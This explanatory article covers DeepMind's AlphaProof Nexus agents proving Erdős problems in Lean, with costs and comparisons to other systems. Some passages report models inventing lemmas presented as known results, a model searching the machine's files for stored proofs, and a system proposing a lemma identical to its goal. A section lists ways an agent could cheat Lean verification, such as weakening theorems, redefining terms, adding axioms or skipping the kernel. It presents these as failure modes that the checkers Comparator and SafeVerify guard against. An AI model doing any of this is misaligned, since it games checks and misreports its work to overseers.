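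Shifting by 3 gives 5, 11, 41, 161, 791, ..., and every member from 161 on is a multiple of 7. Every multiple of a shifted member is therefore a multiple of 5, 7, 11 or 41, and only about 39% of integers are. For every other shift, some prime also divides all but finitely many of the shifted members, so every multiple of a shifted member is a multiple of one of finitely many numbers greater than 1. Any integer that leaves remainder 1 when divided by the product of those numbers is a multiple of none of them. So for every shift, a positive share of the integers are not multiples of any shifted member.

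The powers of 4 (4, 16, 64, ...) are an even easier counterexample. The multiples of $a$ make up $1/a$ of the integers, so the multiples of a set's members have upper density at most the sum of the members' reciprocals. For the powers of 4 this sum is 1/3, and a shift only makes it smaller, so the multiples never make up more than a third of the integers. In 1951 Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved that the reciprocals of any Behrend sequence have an infinite sum, and according to the catalogue's entry it is strange that Erdős asked the question more than 40 years later.

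### Sets with an infinite sum of reciprocals

Erdős's survey requires only that the set be infinite. The condition on reciprocals comes from the Lean version. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 26*, the documentation page for the formal statements, calls a sequence *thick* if its reciprocals sum to infinity, and assumes the sequence is thick in the main question.

With this condition, a yes looks much more plausible. The sum of the reciprocals is the average number of divisors that an integer has in the set, so a thick set gives an infinite average. If the members are pairwise coprime, that is enough, because the share of integers that are multiples of none of them is

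$$\Bigl(1-\frac1{a_1}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac1{a_2}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac1{a_3}\Bigr)\cdots,$$

and this product is 0 exactly when the reciprocals have an infinite sum.

A thick set can fail when its members share a factor. For example, the even numbers are thick, but their multiples have density only 1/2. Shifting by 1 helps for the multiples of any $m$, including the even numbers, because the shifted set contains every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by $m$. A theorem of Dirichlet shows that the reciprocals of those primes add up to infinity. A thick counterexample therefore needs a new obstacle for each of infinitely many shifts.

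Such sets exist. According to the catalogue's entry, a contributor, van Doorn, explained in the comments how to modify Ruzsa's construction to make the sum infinite. One way is to replace each $n_l$ with a long finite arithmetic progression of numbers that have the same prescribed remainders. The reciprocals of an infinite arithmetic progression have an infinite sum, so each finite piece can be long enough to add at least 0.1 to the total. For every shift, one prime still divides all but finitely many members of the shifted set.

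### Tenenbaum's variant

The variant that the agent solved comes from the same survey, where Erdős reports that Tenenbaum thought that perhaps, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some shift makes the density of the multiples greater than $1-\varepsilon$. This is weaker than requiring density 1, so it is easier to prove and harder to disprove. Ruzsa's argument shows that every shift misses some integers, but the share missed might tend to 0 as $k$ grows.

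The survey gives no condition on reciprocals here either, and without one the powers of 4 refute Tenenbaum's guess as well. In January 2026 the catalogue still listed the guess as open, also without the condition. The Lean statement, which carries Tenenbaum's name, requires a thick set. That version was a real problem, and the agent found a counterexample to it.

### Blocks that prepare for many shifts

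Ruzsa's method introduces one new prime at each step, and so handles one new shift. This is too slow if each step is a block of integers whose reciprocals add up to at least 0.1. A shift by 1,000 would leave about 1,000 blocks without a common prime, and the argument doesn't rule out that their multiples include almost every integer.

The agent made each block take care of ten times as many shifts as there were members before it. Let $q_1,q_2,q_3,\dots$ be the primes from 29 on (29, 31, 37, ...), and let $J_m$ be the number of members before block $m$, starting with $J_0=0$. The agent took the product $P_m$ of the first $10J_m$ of these primes and used the Chinese Remainder Theorem to find a number $R_m$ such that

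$$q_j\ \text{divides}\ R_m+j\qquad\text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } 10J_m.$$

Block $m$ consists of $R_m+P_m$, $R_m+2P_m$, $R_m+3P_m$ and so on. Adding $P_m$ doesn't change the remainders, so $q_j$ divides $a+j$ for every member $a$ of the block. With only the first two primes, for example, $R$ could be 463, because 464 is 16 × 29 and 465 is 15 × 31. The next number with this property is 463 + 899 = 1362.

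Each block ends once its reciprocals add up to between 0.1 and 0.2. There are infinitely many blocks, so the whole set is thick.

The written proof omits a condition needed for the first block. No members come before this block, so $P_0$ is 1 and the block is a run of consecutive integers starting at $R_0+1$. Tsoukalas and colleagues require only that $R_0$ be positive. But if $R_0=1$, the first member is 2, and its reciprocal exceeds 0.2. The block can stop in the right range only if $R_0$ is at least 4. Later blocks don't have this problem, because $P_m$ is so large that every reciprocal is tiny.

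With $R_0=9$, the first block is the single number 10. The second block uses the ten primes from 29 to 67, whose product is about $3.5\times10^{16}$. The members of this block are so far apart that the number of them needed for their reciprocals to sum to 0.1 has about 1.5 quadrillion digits.

### Adding up three ranges

Now fix a shift $k\ge1$, and let $m_0$ be the block for which

$$10J_{m_0}\le k<10J_{m_0+1}.$$

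The agent bounded the multiples separately for the members before this block, in it and after it.

Each of the $J_{m_0}$ members before it is larger than $k$ after the shift, so its reciprocal is less than $1/k$. These reciprocals add up to at most $J_{m_0}/k$, which is at most 0.1.

The reciprocals of block $m_0$ itself added up to at most 0.2 before the shift, and the shift makes them smaller.

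The prime $q_k$ was among those used to choose $R_m$ for every later block, so it divides every shifted member of those blocks. All multiples of these members are therefore multiples of $q_k$, which is at least 29. They make up at most 1/29 of the integers, even though there are infinitely many such members and their reciprocals have an infinite sum.

The multiples of the shifted set therefore have upper density at most

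$$0.1+0.2+\frac1{29}\approx0.334,$$

far below the 3/4 in the theorem.

In the example that starts with 10, a shift by 3 turns 10 into 13 and every other member into a multiple of 37, so at most 1/13 + 1/37 of the integers, about 10%, are multiples of a member. For the shift $k=11$, the second block has no reserved prime. If that block stops as soon as its sum reaches 0.1, the bound is about 16%, made up of 1/21 for the first member, just over 0.1 for the second block and 1/71 for everything after it.

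Abram Besicovitch showed in the 1930s that the multiples of an infinite set need not have a natural density, so it matters that the agent's bound is on the upper density. The lower density is never greater than the upper, so the bound rules out a density close to 1 in any of the usual senses. The ambiguity about density that affected problems 125 and 741(i) does not affect this result.

The English proof differs in one small way from the Lean statement on Google DeepMind's page. The Lean statement allows $k=0$, meaning no shift, while the English proof starts at $k=1$ and has no prime that divides the unshifted members. Adding 1 to every member of the agent's set fixes this, since the new set unshifted is the same as the old set shifted by 1.

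### Below any positive share

The argument also works with other constants. The multiples stay below 1% of the integers if the factor 10 is replaced by 300, the construction starts with the prime 307, and each block's reciprocals add up to between 1/600 and 1/300 (with the first block starting above 300). The three bounds are then 1/300, 1/300 and 1/307, which add up to less than 0.01. The same kind of change works for any positive target, so Tenenbaum's guess fails for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, not only for $\varepsilon=1/4$. For $\varepsilon=1$ the Lean statement is trivially true.

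The constants can also vary from block to block. Suppose a factor that grows without limit replaces the 10, and the reciprocals of block $m$ add up to roughly $1/m$. The sum of all the reciprocals is still infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges. But all three bounds tend to 0 as $k$ grows, so for this one set, larger and larger shifts leave almost every integer without a divisor in the shifted set.

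### A shorter route through an old theorem

In the item after Tenenbaum's guess in his survey, Erdős recalls an old theorem of his that leads to another counterexample. By this theorem, for every fixed $c>1$, the density of the integers with a divisor between $t$ and $ct$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows.

The rough reason is that if $n=ab$ with $a$ close to $t$, then $a$ and $b$ each typically have about $\log\log t$ prime factors up to $t$. So $n$ has about twice the usual number of prime factors up to $t$, and few integers have that many.

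Now let $A$ contain all the integers from $N_m$ to $1.1N_m$, for a sequence of starting points $N_1<N_2<\cdots$ that grows very fast. Each run's reciprocals add up to about 0.095, so $A$ is thick. By Erdős's theorem, we can start the runs far enough out that the multiples of the first have density at most 0.002, those of the second at most 0.001, and so on, halving each time. A shift moves the runs further out and makes them relatively narrower, so the same bounds hold for every $k$. The multiples of any finite number of runs then have density below 0.004.

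The upper density also depends on counts that stop shortly after a run begins, before its multiples have thinned out. The reciprocals of a single run sum to about 0.095, so its multiples make up at most about that fraction of the integers up to any $x$. If the starting points grow fast enough, only the latest run needs this cruder bound, because the multiples of all earlier runs have already settled close to their density. The upper density is therefore at most about 0.1 for every shift, including $k=0$.

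Constructing this set requires neither primes nor the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The set is also much denser than the agent's, which has density 0. At the end of each run, $A$ contains at least about one in eleven of the numbers up to that point, so it has positive upper density. But the agent's proof is self-contained, using only remainders and sums of reciprocals, whereas a Lean proof along the second route would also have to include Erdős's theorem.

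The answer is now no to all three questions in the catalogue's entry: Erdős and Tenenbaum's original, the version for thick sets, and Tenenbaum's variant. Both the agent's set and the one made of runs have enormous gaps, so neither has positive *lower* density. The two arguments therefore don't settle whether a set that contains at least a fixed positive share of the numbers up to every large $N$ always has a shift that works.

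## How were the proofs found, and what did they cost?

AlphaProof Nexus looks for proofs directly in Lean. Its agents start from a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be and edit the file until the gap is filled. They rely mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model. In most earlier research-level work with Lean, a person or an AI system first found a proof in ordinary language, which was then translated into Lean.

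### A run on problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the full agent with a run on problem 125, which is about sums of numbers written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and base 4. The file contains the formal statement followed by `sorry`, and markers show that the model may write the proof and add lemmas and definitions but may not change the theorem. In some files the markers also leave the answer open, so the agent has to decide whether to prove or disprove the conjecture.

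The model begins with a *sketch*, an outline that Lean accepts although parts of the proof are missing. A toy sketch looks like this:

```
theorem two_dvd (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := by
    sorry
  rcases h with h | h
  · exact Dvd.dvd.mul_right h (n + 1)
  · exact Dvd.dvd.mul_left h n
```

The theorem is that n(n + 1) is always even. The sketch leaves one claim unproved, that n or n + 1 is even, and derives the theorem from it in the last three lines. Lean confirms the derivation and lists the claim as an open goal, so only this simpler claim remains to be proved.

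In the run on problem 125, the model also received earlier sketches with their ratings and a current plan. It edited the file in pieces, and Lean compiled it after every edit. If an edit used a lemma that isn't in Lean's library, or a step that didn't follow, the error message showed where the problem was. The model then sent the open goals to AlphaProof, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to prove olympiad problems.

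AlphaProof proved five of the six subgoals in the run, and the model split the other into lemmas that AlphaProof could prove. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the run ended with a check of all six.

### Four agents

DeepMind built four versions of the system. In all of them, several *subagents* (copies of the same model) work on a problem in parallel. Each subagent works in *episodes*, which are single conversations in which the model edits the file and reads Lean's output.

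| Agent | Subagents share and rate sketches | Can call AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

The basic agent's subagents never communicate with each other. If a gap remains at the end of an episode, the subagent adds its findings to the file as a comment, and the next episode continues from that file with a fresh conversation. If the final check finds that the theorem has changed, the subagent goes back to the previous version. As soon as one subagent has a proof, the others stop. The prompt includes a warning that some problems may be open and, as encouragement, the story of George Dantzig, who solved two unsolved problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

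In the full agent, the subagents share a pool of sketches. Each episode starts with one sketch to improve and two others for inspiration. To keep the sketches varied, the program sometimes adds an instruction at random, such as "combine ideas from earlier attempts" or "try a completely new approach". Each episode allows at most 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof, and the search on a problem stops after 3,000 episodes.

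A pool like this needs some way to tell promising sketches from hopeless ones. Lean can't provide it, because it only checks whether a file compiles and whether gaps remain. So a faster model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares seven sketches at a time and ranks them. From the rankings the program estimates a strength λ for each sketch, such that sketch 1 beats sketch 2 with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

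The rating is $1200+400\log_{10}\lambda$, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. A sketch rated 400 points above another should win ten out of eleven comparisons.

Always working on the sketch with the highest rating would be risky, because the rating may be wrong. The program therefore takes the 64 best sketches, rescales their ratings to numbers $q$ between 0 and 1, and picks the sketch with the highest value of

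$$q+0.2\,\frac{\sqrt V}{v+1},$$

where $v$ is how often the agent has already started from that sketch and $V$ is the total for all 64. Suppose $V$ is 400. The top sketch, with $q=1$ and 39 earlier uses, scores 1 + 4/40 = 1.1. A middling one, with $q=0.5$ and four earlier uses, scores 0.5 + 4/5 = 1.3, so the next episode starts from the middling one.

AlphaProof runs under a tight limit, typically 400 simulated steps of search per goal. It reports whether it proved the goal, disproved it or did neither. The program stores every proof and disproof so AlphaProof doesn't repeat the work when the same goal appears in another sketch.

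### Two ways to get stuck

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe two recurring patterns in the failed attempts. In one, a sketch looked almost finished but left the whole difficulty of the problem in one unproved lemma. For example, a sketch for the main question of problem 138 could deduce that $W(k)^{1/k}$ tends to infinity from a lemma that $W(k+1)/W(k)$ does. The sketch would compile with only the lemma left to prove, but proving it would mean answering another of Erdős's open questions.

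The model also stated a lemma as a known result and built on it, although no such result existed. Lean allows this as long as the lemma has the placeholder `sorry` for a proof, so an invented lemma can support a proof sketch for a long time. Invented lemmas waste money, but they don't lead to false claims of success, because every lemma in a finished proof needs its own proof.

The instructions in the prompts were evidently not enough. They already prohibited the model from asserting falsehoods or covering several steps of reasoning with one `sorry`. The instructions for the rating model also required a sketch to include the central idea.

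*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Google system that proves theorems in Lean, shows how a proposed lemma can hide the difficulty of a proof. On a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the system unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back again, and proposed the result as a new lemma, which was identical to the goal it was supposed to help prove. Normally a second language model reviews each proposed way of splitting a goal into lemmas and rejects those that don't make the problem easier. The system solved the problem in two attempts with this reviewer and failed in all eight attempts without it.

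### The basic agent on the same nine problems

When DeepMind planned the run on the 353 problems, simpler agents had done poorly on competition problems, so the team used the full agent. Afterwards the team tried all four agents on the nine problems the full agent had solved. Agents A and B made 100 attempts at each problem, with one subagent per attempt. Agents C and D made ten attempts at each problem, with ten subagents per attempt.

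To make the numbers comparable, Tsoukalas and colleagues sorted the single attempts into groups. A group of ten counts as a success if any of its attempts finds a proof, and its cost is the total spent on all ten by the time the first proof is found. For a hard problem where only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the success rate is 1% for single attempts and 10% for groups of ten.

The basic agent solved all nine problems. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but about twice as expensive on the others. Access to AlphaProof alone (agent B) helped on problems 12(ii) and 125 but made little difference on four others.

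The basic agent solved problem 125 in only one of ten groups of ten attempts, according to *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which compares DeepMind's results with those of the paper's own agent. The full agent succeeded in half of its attempts. The published costs cover only successful searches, so they exclude what the basic agent spent on the nine groups that failed. The full agent's advantage on this problem is therefore probably larger than the cost comparison suggests.

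The choice of problems also favours the full agent. All nine were listed because the full agent had solved them, so a problem that only the basic agent could solve would not appear. Nobody has reported running the basic agent on all 353 problems, where it might find fewer proofs or partly different ones.

The agent succeeded in half of its attempts at problem 125, so it probably missed other provable statements among the 344 problems it failed to solve. A second pass over the same list might well add a few more proofs.

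Sharing sketches helped only when many subagents worked at once. With a single subagent, the full agent did worse than the basic one. With three or six subagents, the full agent was more efficient than with ten on the easier problems, but no better on the hardest.

The choice of language model mattered more than any of this. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic agent with one of two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent proved none of the nine in 100 attempts each. Gemini 3.0 Flash with AlphaProof as a tool also proved none. AlphaProof on its own failed on all nine, even with more than twice the computing time per problem that it used within the full agent, so it could fill gaps in a good plan but couldn't come up with one.

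Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's performance surprising. They attribute it to the rapid improvement of language models and the value of Lean's feedback, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

### What a proof cost

Costs varied widely between problems. The cheapest was 741(ii), the basis that Erdős could never quite finish constructing, at roughly 5 to 23 dollars on average. The table gives the approximate average cost of a successful search with the most expensive of the four agents, taken from charts in the preprint.

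| Problem | Highest average cost, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 152 | about 1,000 |
| 12(i) | about 600 |
| 125 | about 600 |
| 12(ii) | about 400 |
| 138 | about 350 |
| 741(i) | at most about 300 |
| 846 | at most about 300 |
| 26 | about 250 |
| 741(ii) | at most about 23 |

The length of a proof doesn't reliably indicate how much it cost to find. The proof for 138 takes only a few lines, and the one for 152 uses only counting, but a search for either could cost hundreds of dollars. Costs also varied widely between searches on the same problem, especially for 12(ii) and 152, and the most expensive successful searches cost more than 1,500 dollars. Some searches took around 40 hours or longer, with a cut-off at 48 hours.

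The preprint's summary puts the cost at "a few hundred dollars" per problem. That is about right for a search that succeeds, but it leaves out AlphaProof, which used about 27.5 hours on Google's AI chips per problem, worth about 60 dollars. The figures are also based on the lower of two prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs more when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They don't include the time of the people who wrote the formal statements and checked the results.

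The largest cost omitted is that of the 344 searches that found nothing. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable was a significant expense, but they give no total. As a rough estimate, if every search cost $360 ($300 for the language models and $60 for AlphaProof), the whole run would have cost about $127,000, or $14,000 for each of the nine proofs. The true figure may be higher, because a failed search continues until it reaches its limit.

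Someone who wants to settle a particular Erdős problem can't expect to do it for a few hundred dollars, because that pays for only one search, and about one search in 40 on this list succeeded. The Decoder notes that this is close to the one to two percent success rate that the mathematician Terence Tao had given for AI on Erdős problems.

### A simpler agent from Meta

In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues at Meta used their own agent, h1, to rerun six of the nine problems: 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152. They used the same language model as DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any difference in results had to come from the program around the model. They wanted to know whether a simple loop that runs for long enough does as well as an elaborate search procedure.

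h1 resembles DeepMind's basic agent. One model edits one Lean file, and Lean compiles it after each edit. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks the proof. If the check fails, another call to a language model condenses the conversation into a summary of what worked and what didn't, and the next round starts from there. h1 also has tools that the basic agent lacks. The model can search Lean's library for useful lemmas, look up definitions, and test a few lines of code without touching the main file.

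The agent had no access to the internet or to existing solutions. After the model used Lean in some runs to search the computer's files for a stored proof, Moalla and colleagues added to the instructions that there was nothing to find. They also told the model not to give up just because a problem is open, and told the summarising model not to pass on any conclusion that a problem is too hard. One attempt with these detailed instructions did better on the six problems than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt limited to $150.

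h1 made 16 attempts at each problem. The table compares the results on the five problems that all three agents solved at least once, which excludes 125. As in DeepMind's figures, the costs are averages over successful searches.

| Agent | Success rate | Average cost, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | 121 |
| Basic agent, groups of three attempts | 75.4% | 191 |
| Full agent, one attempt with ten subagents | 76% | 317, plus AlphaProof |

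On these five problems, a single long attempt with h1 was therefore cheaper and more successful than the full agent. Counting only successful searches can distort such a comparison, because it leaves out what an agent spends on failures. When Moalla and colleagues included their own agent's failures, its average cost at the same success rate rose only from 121 to 138 dollars. They couldn't do the same for DeepMind's agents, because DeepMind didn't publish the cost of the failed searches.

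Within h1, letting one attempt continue was usually cheaper than starting several. Reaching an 82.5% success rate cost $202 with groups of three attempts, compared with $138 for a single attempt. At larger budgets, though, running several attempts achieved higher success rates. Problem 152 again took the most effort. Ten parallel attempts found a proof 87.5% of the time, at an average cost of $483, including failures.

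Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures. It settled eight (3.4%), two of them after their wording was corrected. One of the eight is a statement from problem 138 that $W(k)/2^k$ tends to infinity. The rate is only slightly higher than DeepMind's 2.5%, but the lists differ too much for a close comparison.

### Problem 125 again

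All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 failed because Lean took too long to respond and h1 could not recover. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of their interface to Lean, so it's unclear whether h1 would have found a proof if the interface had been more robust.

If the 16 failures count, h1 succeeds in 68.75% of single attempts across all six problems, slightly below the full agent's 71.67%. With groups of ten attempts, h1 reaches 83.3%, the rate for an agent that always solves five of the six problems and never solves the sixth. The basic agent reaches 81.8% with groups of the same size.

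Kung and colleagues' system, LEAP, proved all nine problems, including 125. It also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no specialised prover such as AlphaProof. It started from the formal statements and definitions, without reference proofs or web search.

LEAP relies heavily on dividing problems into lemmas. It first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it writes a plan in ordinary language and turns the plan into a Lean sketch whose only gaps are the new lemmas. It records everything in a graph. A goal may have several alternative plans, and LEAP proves the goal once it has proved every lemma in any one of them. Plans can share a lemma, which LEAP then has to prove only once.

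LEAP's proof of problem 125 shows that the problem can be solved without AlphaProof or a pool of rated sketches. But LEAP, like DeepMind's full agent, has a built-in procedure for breaking a hard goal into smaller ones, so its proof doesn't show that a simple loop is enough. The only simple loop known to have proved 125 is the basic agent, which succeeded in one group out of ten. Kung and colleagues don't report what LEAP's nine proofs cost or how many attempts they took.

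## Are all nine new answers to open questions of Erdős?

DeepMind's agents and LEAP both found Lean proofs of all nine formal statements, so the statements are almost certainly true. But all nine count as new answers to open questions of Erdős only on a generous count. A strict count gives five: problems 12 (counting its two parts as one), 125, 138, 152 and 741(ii).

In January 2026 Tao called the solution of another Erdős problem, number 728, a milestone. An AI system had solved it more or less on its own, in the spirit Erdős seemed to have intended. Nobody could find the result in the literature, although there were similar results with similar proofs. Lean can't check any of these points. It can confirm that a proof is correct, though even that takes some care when an AI system writes the file.

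### Ways to cheat in Lean

A file can compile in Lean without proving what it is supposed to prove. An agent could put a weaker theorem under the old name, or keep the theorem and redefine one of its terms. For example, if the definition of a Sidon set excluded every set with more than three members, the statement of problem 152 about large Sidon sets would be true because no large Sidon sets would exist. An agent could also declare the result an axiom, or use an option that makes Lean skip its kernel, the core program that checks every step.

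Adamczewski and Bloom list tricks like these when they describe Comparator, a proof checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submitted file separately, and requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to be identical in both. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. DeepMind used a different checker, SafeVerify, for the same purpose.

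The remaining risk is a bug in Lean or in the checker. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI grants that Lean surely has bugs but expects false proofs to get through very rarely. The risk hardly matters for the nine, because the arguments are short enough to check by hand. Six of the preprint's authors wrote English versions of the proofs with help from an agent's drafts. The slips described in earlier sections, such as the two swapped reasons in the proof for 152, are in the English text and don't affect the Lean proofs.

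### What did Erdős mean?

DeepMind's experts compared each solved statement with the original question, but people often notice a mistake in a statement only when they read a proof. A statement that is false because its writer overlooked a case tends to have a quick disproof that reveals the mistake. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their agents very useful for detecting such errors. The problem with "density" in 741(i) became apparent in much the same way, after the agent disproved the literal version.

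A harder case is a Lean statement that faithfully copies something Erdős published but may not have intended. In November 2025 an AI system proved problem 124. Bloom confirmed in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". Bloom usually decides which source counts for the catalogue. According to Quanta Magazine, he worked out the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős's wording was unclear.

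A statement that nobody disputes can still be a side issue. When an entry contained several questions, Bloom chose one for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 hard problems that Epoch AI released in September 2026. He picked the question that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. For problem 138 he chose the main question, so the agent's theorem about the gap between successive van der Waerden numbers would get no credit on that benchmark.

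### Solutions that already existed

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine, which tells this story, also reports that a different DeepMind team went through 700 problems marked open and announced in January 2026 that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Tao wrote in his post about problem 728 that for most earlier AI solutions, someone later found a solution in the literature.

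It is not surprising that at least one of the nine answers traces back to earlier work. People notice such links mainly in the catalogue's discussion threads, where a participant connected the answer to 846 with the 2023 paper by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. Tao also started a wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues cite it.

Many solutions lie between new and known. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao spoke of the degree to which earlier literature "contaminates" a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results, which can be legitimate research.

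Problem 846 is hard to place on this spectrum because its answer was already in the literature, but the agent probably didn't copy it. The agent's proof uses triangles in graphs, while Reiher and colleagues used tic-tac-toe boards in many dimensions. The answer to Problem 125 was new, but the main step of the proof, or something very close to it, was already in Hasler and Melfi's paper. It's hard to tell from the proof whether the model had picked up the step there or found it independently.

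### Five or nine

The strict count includes a result only if Erdős posed the question, the answer doesn't depend on what he meant by it, and the answer didn't already follow from published work. Problem 12 counts once because the answer to part (ii) implies the answer to part (i).

| Problem | What bears on the count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | Follows from 12(ii) | Together with 12(ii) |
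| 12(ii) | Open since 1970, though a small change to the 1970 construction would have settled it | Yes |
| 26 (variant) | Tenenbaum's guess, with a condition added in the Lean version | No |
| 125 | Settles natural and lower density; upper density was a separate question | Yes |
| 138 (variant) | A side question, but one that Erdős asked himself | Yes |
| 152 | Proves more than Erdős and his co-authors asked for | Yes |
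| 741(i) | The answer is no for natural density, yes for upper density and unknown for lower density | No |
| 741(ii) | An OpenAI model also solved it, independently | Yes |
| 846 | Follows from a 2023 paper | No |

The generous count takes every formal statement that the collection listed as unsolved when the run began, which gives nine.

A stricter count could also exclude 741(ii) and 138, leaving the results on 12, 125 and 152. OpenAI's solution of 741(ii) became public almost two months before DeepMind's preprint, although DeepMind may have posted its own in the discussion thread before that. The question solved under 138 is not the main one in its entry. Of all nine, 152 is the clearest case, because Erdős and his co-authors asked the question in a survey, the Lean statement needed no amendment, and nobody has pointed to an earlier answer.

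The catalogue marks whole entries, rather than individual questions, as solved or open. Adamczewski and Bloom recorded in September 2026 that it listed entries 26, 125, 152, 741 and 846 as solved, and 12 and 138 as open. The two questions that news reports single out, which had stood for 56 years, belong to an entry that is still open because its third question, about reciprocals, is unsolved.

Adamczewski and Bloom call problems 26, 125, 152 and 846 "unambiguously resolved". This describes the entries fairly but is generous to the agent, because Ruzsa had answered the original question of problem 26 before Erdős's 1995 survey appeared, and the answer to 846 could have been found since 2023. Adamczewski and Bloom also write that the lower-density version of 741(i) remains open, which DeepMind's documentation page had left unclear.

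The article in *Science* kept the preprint's headline figure of nine out of 353, according to 张.

### How impressive are the nine?

People wrote the formal statements and corrected two of them, but nobody steered the agent's search. In his lecture, Tao complained that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics without the failures, often don't disclose the costs, and leave it unclear how much people guided the work. DeepMind was more open than most on all three points, but it didn't report the cost of the failed searches.

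Specialists had also worked on some of the questions without answering them, such as Elsholtz and Planitzer on 12(i), Hasler and Melfi on 125, and Erdős, Sárközy and Sós on 152.

The commentary beside the *Science* article takes this favourable view, declaring that the age of AI in research mathematics had arrived. So does Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, which describes systems like this one as becoming strong collaborators whose results others can check independently. The mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, was the first research mathematician to work with AlphaProof Nexus. He helped validate its solutions and write the English proofs, so his university is not an outside source.

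Bloom is less enthusiastic. He has criticised the use of his catalogue as a benchmark because the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort had gone into them. He thinks many AI solutions modify standard techniques and concern forgotten problems, but he and Adamczewski name three exceptions, problems 90, 146 and 183, which are all famous in their fields. None of the three is among the nine. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he chose for a benchmark. If his estimate includes the three famous problems, it can include at most two of the nine, and other problems solved by AI are also candidates for those two places.

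Problem 90, the unit distance problem, is an example of the higher standard. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026, the day before DeepMind posted its preprint, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that".

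Problem 1196, a less famous example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. Some prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the problem. The method seemed entirely new for problems of this kind, whereas the nine AlphaProof Nexus proofs use textbook tools.

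But a short proof from textbook tools is weak evidence that a problem was easy. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. How hard people had tried seems a better measure. Problems 12, 125 and 152 stand out by that measure, although much of the work on 12 went into finite sets and sets with pairwise coprime members. There is no sign that anyone had seriously attempted the gap in 138 or the split in 741(i). Problems 12, 125 and 152 also remain under the strictest count and were the most expensive for DeepMind's agents, so they are probably the best of the nine. The others look more like what a search through hundreds of neglected questions would turn up.

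Some mathematicians are more concerned about how such results affect mathematics. 张 reports a worry that using AI on a large scale could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them.

Wouter van Doorn, who modified Ruzsa's construction for problem 26, still enjoys the work. He considers current AI clearly better at mathematics than he is, but says the proofs he ends up writing are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. Some of the nine results have also been generalized or simplified. Bloom extended the theorem on problem 138 to two lengths, and the agent's progression-free blocks turned out to be unnecessary for problem 12.

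According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, the mathematicians who worked with the system said that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. They could concentrate on the gaps in a proof sketch because Lean had already checked the rest.

### Which problems the agent got to try

The 353 statements were those that contributors had written in Lean by February 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom object that nobody had selected them for mathematical interest and that they include parts of problems and variants of very different strength. Two of the nine solved statements are variants.

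Restricting a run to Lean limits the problems it can solve in two ways. The question must be expressible with definitions that are in Lean's library or quick to add, and Nature describes the limited range of mathematics that Lean can handle as the big catch of such systems. The proof must also be feasible to write in Lean. The unit distance conjecture is easy to state, but a later Lean version of OpenAI's 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, this was mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that the library didn't have.

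The nine proofs mainly use the Chinese Remainder Theorem, Dirichlet's approximation theorem, Ramsey's theorem and a lot of counting. This may be partly because the agent had to write its proofs in Lean. The shorter route to problem 26, for example, might have required a Lean proof of Erdős's theorem on divisors.

The subject matter helped too. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, and Quanta Magazine notes that language models have had more success in these fields than in others.

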